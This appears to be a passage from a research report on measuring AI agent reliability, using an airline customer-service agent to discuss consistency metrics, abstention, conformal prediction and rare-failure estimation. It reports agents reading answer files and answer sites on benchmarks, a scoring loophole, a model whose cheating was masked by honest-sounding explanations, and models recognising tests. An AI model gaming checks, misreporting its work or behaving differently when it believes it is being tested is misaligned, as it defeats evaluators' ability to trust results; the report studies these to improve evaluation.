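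### Faults and rewording

Most models in the study lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and the other kept 62%. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Scores for handling reworded prompts on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle real technical failures but not a casually worded question.

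The two tests weren't equally severe, though. The fault test interferes with 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see an error in only

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021,

or about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, that is a 19% chance of seeing any error at all. Every run of the rewording test, by contrast, starts from an altered instruction. The high fault scores are good evidence that agents survive an occasional timeout, but they say little about an afternoon when the airline's booking system keeps going down.

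Some of the sensitivity to wording may also come from rewordings that change the meaning. In one published example, a customer who has "3 checked bags" instead says they will "have a few bags with me", three in total. A person at a check-in desk might well take those for hand luggage, so an agent that fails after such a change may have understood the new message correctly. The example comes from a stronger level of rewording than the one used for the main results, but the same language model wrote both kinds.

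Prompt sensitivity was lower on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little when prompts were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer-service agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same tool calls. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a completely different search, and later steps build on it. An airline can take some comfort from the τ-bench result, but it should expect its agent to become more sensitive to wording as it gets more tools and freedom.

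### Changes that an average hides

All three robustness scores compare average accuracy before and after a change, so they miss gains and losses that cancel out. For example, customers might start adding irrelevant details to their messages, such as their holiday plans. If this makes 40 tasks out of 1,000 go from always right to always wrong, and another 40 go the other way, average accuracy stays the same and the robustness score is a perfect 1, even though customers who relied on the first 40 tasks have lost a service that used to work. The study's protocol includes irrelevant text only at its most severe setting, and the reported runs used the medium one.

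To catch such changes, the airline would have to compare results task by task. This takes some care, because results also flip when nothing has changed. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, with five mixed tasks out of 26, two runs of the same task disagree about 13% of the time. If p is a task's success rate with the original message and q is its success rate with the altered one, then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

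The first two terms give the chance that an original run and an altered run disagree. The bracket is the average of the rate at which two original runs disagree and the rate at which two altered runs disagree. Subtracting it leaves only the effect of the change. In the holiday example, (p − q)² averages 0.08 over the 1,000 tasks, although the robustness score shows no effect. The airline needs at least two runs of each version to calculate this, which a consistency test already requires.

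### Problems in the benchmarks and the metrics

A reliability score also depends on the quality of the test. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or policies that contradict each other, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. On the cleaned set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 71.8%, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that handles a task correctly and says so looks overconfident. It also looks perfectly consistent, because it is marked as failing every time.

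On GAIA, the team found that agents could read a file containing the correct answers, could recognise the benchmark from a folder's name, and sometimes went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team fixed these problems and a fault that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. The organisers of *TAU-bench Airline*, another leaderboard run by the same university, withdrew results from a scaffold whose worked examples included tasks from the test.

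The preprint's outcome consistency formula also needed correcting, because it gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs out of five or in two. After four readers pointed this out, the team replaced it with (2p − 1)², so older consistency figures aren't comparable with the current ones.

The new formula still flatters agents when there are few runs. An agent that really succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed or fail three times in a row by luck, and then it appears perfectly consistent. On average, K runs of a task give a score of

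(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

Agent B's true consistency is 0.36, but it would score about 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.57 with three. The team chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, not to estimate a wider population. An airline cares about future runs, so it should correct for the overestimate or run each task more times.

The metrics are only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and zero at 50%, so agents near 50% can be more inconsistent. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that gives its average success rate as its confidence after every task, without knowing which tasks it got right, scores 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench, that comes to 0.837, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. Gemini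 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.853 this way but scored 0.83. The predictability of these agents on τ-bench therefore depends more on their success rate than on any knowledge of their own mistakes.

Calibration and discrimination are more informative when considered separately. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's models are the best calibrated. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Discrimination matters when confidence scores are used to decide which answers to withhold.

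### Does enough capability make these measurements unnecessary?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability with it, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones.

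Their reply is right, but the sceptic has more of a point than they allow, because the scores are linked to accuracy. Some comparisons hold up despite this link. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than GPT-5.5 (52.5% against 62.8%) and so had more room to be inconsistent, yet its outcome consistency was higher (0.73 against 0.60), which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Consistency also still matters as agents get better. An airline agent that is 99% accurate makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests. If all 100 concern pet transport, the airline can send pet questions to staff, but it can't do this if the mistakes are scattered at random.

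The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one or get around an obstacle. Training too hard for consistency could also discourage models from learning new strategies through exploration. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that users can give a metric less weight or leave it out.

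That seems a sufficient answer for the airline. It wants the same outcome for customers in the same position, but it doesn't need the agent to check the fare rules and search for flights in a fixed order, as long as the identity check comes first. A rule requiring that check first would serve the airline better than a high score for consistent action order. Consistency can also be a bad sign. If an agent wrongly refuses every refund to passengers with two surnames, each of those passengers would be better off with an agent that decided correctly half the time.

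### How far these results reach

Two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do, and the researchers tested each with only one scaffold. Another scaffold might produce quite different scores. GPT-4o judged whether agents had broken the constraints, and it makes mistakes. It reviewed whole conversations and not just final results, which helps because an agent can reach the right outcome after skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

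The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the scores don't cover the systems now on sale. The methods, especially pass^k and the comparison of individual tasks, should remain useful longer than the scores.

Nobody has yet separated the sources of variation well enough to say what would reduce it. Researchers could record the web pages and customer messages from one run and replay them in the next, on a server that always adds numbers in the same order. Any remaining variation would come from the random choice of tokens. They could then restore the other sources one at a time, starting with batch size, and count how many tasks' results change. If wording mattered much more than rounding, developers would do better to train on varied requests than to pay for perfectly repeatable servers. The experiment would need hundreds of tasks with checked answer keys, and researchers should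 publish the results of every run so that others can calculate pass^k without reconstructing it from averages.

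## Predicting which tasks the system will get wrong

If the airline knows in advance which requests its agent will fail on, it can send only those to staff. If the agent fails on one request in ten, staff would then handle 1,000 requests a day instead of checking all 10,000. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the Princeton reliability results, therefore treats a 90% success rate as unacceptable for agents that work without review if their failures are unpredictable.

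*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions that need probability calculations and questions where the science is still changing. Because these weaknesses are predictable, a clinic could send both types of question to a genetic counsellor. Asking a second model would help less, because models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions.

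The airline has two ways to predict failures: people's judgement and the agent's own confidence.

### What people expect from a model

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and data reformatting. The researchers estimated how hard people would find each question and marked every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model gave no real answer).

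Models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so human judgement helped somewhat in predicting errors. But users still needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering, and wrong answers replaced much of the earlier avoidance. Models also generally didn't avoid hard questions more than easy ones. In a second study, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to verify.

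The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Much of the older models' avoidance was text that didn't address the question, while the later models more often explained why they weren't answering. Still, users can spot gibberish much more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, no participant changed their estimate, and wrong answers were more likely to lead to a change than right ones.

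Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these beliefs, then compared the predictions with the results of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569, if people use a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but it came last, at 0.379, if they require 99% confidence. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious. But the best score at 99% was 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca. At that threshold the score mostly measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong, so they doubted Alpaca's wrong answers about one percentage point more than GPT-4's. The result is better evidence that people misjudged every model than that they misjudged GPT-4 most.

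### Uneven ability in newer models

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, and reasoning has fixed some of the failures on easy tasks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

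AI abilities are still uneven in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "jagged" because models match experts on difficult tests yet fail at some basic tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly failed to produce valid chess positions, although it had loaded software that could have checked them. The paper acknowledges that a later release may fix this example, but it argues more broadly that developers should try to make failures less frequent and make them something people can detect and interpret.

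The subject of a task doesn't reliably indicate whether the system will get it wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' success varied widely even when they predicted different facts about the cases in a single dataset. An agent that correctly predicts which passengers will miss a connection may therefore be poor at predicting which will ask for a refund.

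People's sense of difficulty can also mislead them about which tasks an AI will get wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering quiz questions together, AI outperformed people by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions, while 18% were hard for both. The questions were adversarial, so these shares don't describe everyday work. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices substantially better than an AI's. Knowing which bookings confuse new staff gives a supervisor only a rough idea of which ones the agent will get wrong.

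### Calibration and discrimination

The agent can also estimate its own chance of success. Suppose it reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination score is 0.5, the same as random guessing, because it reports the same confidence for failures as for successes.

Suppose another agent reports 60% after every success and 50% after every failure. Its calibration is poor, but its discrimination is perfect, and the airline could catch every failure by reviewing anything below 55%. With enough past results, the airline can also correct the numbers by reading "60%" as 100% and "50%" as zero. This kind of correction wouldn't help the first agent, because its failures and successes have the same score.

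Models tend to be overconfident, but their confidence is still somewhat useful for predicting whether they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success before they attempted single-step tasks, with extended reasoning turned off. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* also found that models were poorly calibrated on individual cases, but their answers were more accurate where their estimates were more extreme. Asking a model to rate its skill at a whole type of task was less useful.

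Asking models how confident they are may not be the best way to predict their failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that better calibration in recent agents had not always brought better discrimination. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves in other ways too, and for most models at least one of these ratings predicted failure better than confidence did. Ratings of effort added the most predictive information beyond confidence, especially in open models. This is encouraging for the airline, which could easily collect such ratings.

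### Choosing when to hand over

Abstention means declining to answer. In the simplest version, the agent acts when its confidence is above a threshold and passes everything else to a person. The airline's trade-off might look like this, with invented figures for a well-calibrated agent:

| Confidence | Requests a day | Wrong if the agent handles them |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 99.5% | 2,000 | 10 |
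| 95% | 1,400 | 70 |
| 70% | 600 | 180 |

If a handover costs €2 and staff make no mistakes, the daily cost depends on the threshold and on how much each error costs:

| The agent handles | Handed over | Errors | Cost at €20 an error | Cost at €200 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 266 | €5,320 | €53,200 |
| 95% confidence and above | 600 | 86 | **€2,920** | €18,400 |
| 99.5% and above | 2,000 | 16 | €4,320 | **€7,200** |
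| 99.9% only | 4,000 | 6 | €8,120 | €9,200 |

Acting is cheaper than handing over when (1 − p) × (cost of an error) is less than the cost of a handover, where p is the chance of being right. If a handover costs €2, the threshold for p is 1 − 2/20 = 90% for a €20 policy mistake and 1 − 2/200 = 99% for a €200 refund mistake, so a single threshold for the whole agent would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

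This reduction in errors depends on discrimination, meaning that the agent reports lower confidence on the requests it is more likely to get wrong. If an agent made the same 266 errors but reported 97.3% confidence every time, the airline would have no basis for choosing which requests to hand over. Handing over 2,000 requests at random would leave about 213 errors instead of 16.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, describes the risk-coverage curve, a standard way to compare systems across all thresholds. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. For the airline's agent, risk falls from 2.7% at full coverage to 0.2% at 80% coverage and 0.1% at 60%. It can't fall further without a finer confidence score, because six errors a day get the same score as the agent's safest answers. If all six are wrong refunds,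 the airline still misses its target of one a day.

### Why models guess

Abstention works only if models admit uncertainty, and Kalai and colleagues argue that both training and testing push them not to. Their account of pretraining starts from a sorting problem: given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, decide which are valid. A language model can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

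error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday that never appears in the training text, sorting is little better than a coin toss, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. A calibrated base model that names a date will therefore nearly always be wrong.

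We can estimate how many facts never appear in the training text from the number that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no credit. On those tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

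They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects +0.2 and should answer. At 90% the penalty is 9. The airline's €20 mistakes fit this exactly: a right answer saves a €2 handover, and a wrong one costs €18 more than a handover would, nine times as much.

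### Testing the proposal

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

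The researchers then tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check | Net score when told the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
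| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check reduced accuracy in every model but raised every net score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Telling the models the penalty also helped. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything.

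The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises a useful remedy, but it doesn't show that developers would train better models if benchmarks changed. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so headline scores evidently aren't all that determines whether a model is released. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users seldom state a threshold, so a model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and still guess when a passenger asks about baggage.

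The theory also has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework it builds on treats whatever the training documents contain as fact, with no separate notion of truth. The singleton argument also fails to explain invented references, since most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such details poorly. The lower bound applies to calibrated base models, so hallucination isn't inevitable for a finished product. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise declines would never hallucinate, though it would be useful for little else. The airline's rule 4, which limits the agent to policies in the current documents, applies the same idea to one kind of question.

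### How often models decline

Benchmarks that reward abstention show large differences between models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores factual knowledge as 100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions), so a wrong guess lowers the score. All but one of the models it tested attempted at least 65% of the questions.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed equal knowledge, each describing 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and an airline agent that did the same would hand 5,000 requests a day to staff.

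Models do much better when they are asked about something that doesn't exist and the prompt lets them decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented microbial species and allowed "NA" as an answer. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time, far better than its record on SimpleQA, perhaps because an unfamiliar name is easier to recognise than a wrong date for a real person.

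Customers' questions can also be unanswerable because they leave something out or assume something false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still not say so. If that holds for current models, developers might improve abstention by reading the internal signal instead of asking the model.

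### What conformal prediction guarantees

A confidence threshold works only as well as the confidence scores it is applied to. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee even when those scores are poor.

Suppose the agent has to decide which of 40 fare rules applies to a request, and it scores each rule by how badly it fits. The airline takes 999 past requests for which staff have recorded the right rule, and sorts the scores the agent gives those right rules from best fit to worst. The 990th score becomes the cut-off. For each new request, the agent keeps every rule that fits at least that well. If exactly one rule remains, the agent applies it. Otherwise, it passes the request to staff.

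The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the old ones. The right rule's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 99% chance of landing in the first 990, so the agent keeps the right rule at least 99% of the time. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Bad scores don't break the guarantee, but they leave more rules in the set and send more requests to staff.

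A related method can set the abstention threshold for free text, which has no list of 40 possible answers. The airline takes n past requests and counts how many the agent would have answered wrongly at each threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than its target. With 9,999 past requests and a target of 1 in 1,000, the chosen threshold can allow at most nine wrong answers.

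Both guarantees are averages over all requests, so the misses could all fall in one language, or among the requests where only one rule remained. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% miss rate allows 100 misses. If 8,000 of those requests have one rule left and all the misses fall among them, the agent would apply the wrong rule to 1.25% of the 8,000, more than the 1% the airline might expect.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee altogether, because a new kind of request no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the ranking. Suppose the airline introduces a new fare that accounts for 10% of requests, and the agent drops the right rule for 30% of them. The overall miss rate becomes

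0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%,

or 390 requests a day instead of 100, and nothing in the method would alert anyone. If only the mix of familiar requests has changed, and the airline knows how, it can give the past cases new weights to match. For a fare that none of the past cases involved, it needs new requests with answers that staff have checked.

Researchers have not yet found a confidence signal that reliably separates correct actions from mistakes in situations that weren't used to set the threshold. They could test candidates, including self-rated effort and internal signals, by fixing a threshold on familiar English requests and then introducing new fares, languages and booking systems one at a time. Publishing the risk-coverage curve for each change would show where an agent still hands over tasks when it should, and where it keeps acting as confidently as before.

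## Estimating failure rates in real use before release

Some failures will get through however well the agent hands over doubtful requests, and the airline wants to know how many before customers encounter them. Running many tests and counting the failures works well for common failures but badly for the rare ones at the bottom of the airline's list.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the agent passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

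p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. An agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such runs.

After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, so at 10,000 requests a day the agent could still fail three times a day. The airline's strictest limits need far more tests:

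| Failure | Limit | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails | Clean tests as days of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding the wrong amount | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 |
| Cancelling a flight the customer wanted | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 30 |
| Showing a passenger's details to somebody else | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,740,000 | 300 |

An agent that barely meets the cancellation limit would pass all 300,000 tests only 5% of the time. Even an agent ten times better would fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs. The airline also needs new tests after each fix, because a developer can make the agent pass the test it failed without fixing the wider problem.

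The tests have to be independent too. If the airline writes 3,000 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times, it has 300,000 tests. But if the agent's failures depend on the scenario and not the wording, those tests provide little more evidence than the original 3,000.

The airline can afford this much testing. If a simulated conversation costs 10 cents, 300,000 of them cost €30,000, as much as 15 wrong cancellations. Recognising the failures may be harder. A checker that raises a false alarm in 1 conversation out of 1,000 gives staff 300 false alarms to read. If it misses half the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

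### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

For software that can kill people, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets such as one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342 years on 1,000 computers running at once.

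Butler and Finelli also ruled out some shortcuts. Engineers would still need far too much testing to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. They also can't rely on a vote among several separately written programs, because at this level of reliability nobody can run enough tests to show that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record entitles anyone to believe. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, then after n clean tests

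chance that the next m are also clean = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

An agent that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has only about a 50% chance of getting through its first day without one, if it handles 10,000 tasks that day. Higher confidence requires good reasons, from outside the tests, to think the system is reliable. For extremely high reliability targets, nearly all the confidence has to come from those reasons, and Littlewood and Strigini found the available ones too weak.

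These arguments leave most of the airline's limits within reach, but they do apply to a developer whose model is used worldwide. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. There are also few outside reasons for confidence in a general-purpose model, since it has no components with known failure rates.

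### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information. A request on which the agent fails once in 1,000 runs will usually look the same as one on which it never fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that hidden difference to predict failures at a scale larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of requests from the same source as the requests in real use.
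2. For each request, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests than the sample contained.

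The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, which gives a straight line.

Suppose the airline measures the chance of a wrong cancellation on 1,000 past requests. For the riskiest 1 in 100 the chance is at least 10⁻⁴, and for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 it is at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its size. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks to three-quarters again with each tenfold increase in requests:

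| Number of requests | Expected chance of failure on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Small chances also add up across requests. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, though no single request looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

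The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were more accurate in a test closer to ordinary use, where 100,000 system prompts set the model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. In that test, forecasts of the highest probability of choosing a harmful action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the test used multiple-choice questions, which are a weak guide to what an agent does.

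The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and that the sample is large enough for the straight-line trend to have begun. It also relies on only ten data points. Step 2 takes little compute when the behaviour is one exact sentence, because the developer can read its probability directly from the model. But an agent can reach a wrong cancellation in many ways, so the airline would have to run each request thousands of times to estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000.

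### Making rare failures common enough to count

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the failure more frequent on purpose and then correcting for it. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels a flight in 1 run out of 100,000. The developer alters a copy so that it does so in 1 run out of 10, with every route to the failure 10,000 times as likely as before. In 1,000 runs the copy fails about 100 times. Each failure counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is

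100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000,

which is correct, and it took 1,000 runs instead of several hundred thousand. The danger is that the altered copy may neglect some routes. If half the real failures happen in a way the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually come out at half the true rate, with nothing to show that it is wrong.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose one particular token as the most likely next word. In one approach, they searched for inputs that produce the token, then corrected for the search having made those inputs more common than they would be at random. In another, they recorded the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the point where the token would rank first. Searching was more accurate than extrapolating,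 and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

More recent work keeps the input fixed and estimates how often the model's random word choices lead to a bad output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 samples matched ordinary sampling with 10,000 on most of the harmful requests tested. Yang and colleagues estimate much rarer events by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common. They guide the adjustment with a measure of how close each output comes to the event, so they can start without any examples of it. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

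Those results come from models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and from events chosen because the researchers could verify their true probability, such as whether a given token appears. An airline agent also involves tools, a database and a customer who replies. Even a tenfold error would matter to the airline, because with a forecast of 1 in 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a range that covers three rows of its table of limits. For now, these methods are more useful for warning developers about a failure than for certifying that it is rare enough.

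### Where tests and real use differ

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and many tests don't. Developers often choose hard cases, which helps them find faults but does little to show how often those faults occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare rates in real use with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about violence, over 1,000 times the rate in real conversations. On extremism, four successive models gave no unsafe answers in the test, while the rate in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. No single conversion factor could turn these test scores into real rates.

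Public benchmarks have further weaknesses. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could no longer separate the leading models well. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Wrong answer keys, like those in nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks, matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose an airline runs 300,000 tests and its system really fails three of them. If the answer key is wrong in 1 test out of 1,000, the run also produces about 300 false failures, and the airline has to find the three real ones among them.

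Loopholes in scoring can hide failures. For example, if a test passes every conversation the agent marks as resolved, an agent can pass by marking everything as resolved. This can be hard to spot even when reading the transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking some solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader at first seemed wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the numbers in them differed from those in the code.

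### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests, fails at rate r when it believes the situation is real, and fails at rate s when it knows it is a test. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × r + a × s.

If the agent recognises half of its tests and never fails the ones it recognises (s = 0), the measured failure rate is half the real one. This error is small compared with those of the forecasting methods. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the measured rate is a hundredth of the real one, which makes the testing useless.

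Leading models can recognise nearly all conventional tests when asked. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts of its own work came from a test. It said yes for 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, and for 5.4% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

Models think about being tested unprompted less often than they recognise a test when asked, but unprompted cases seem to be becoming more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo had only a few days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial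 evidence about its alignment.

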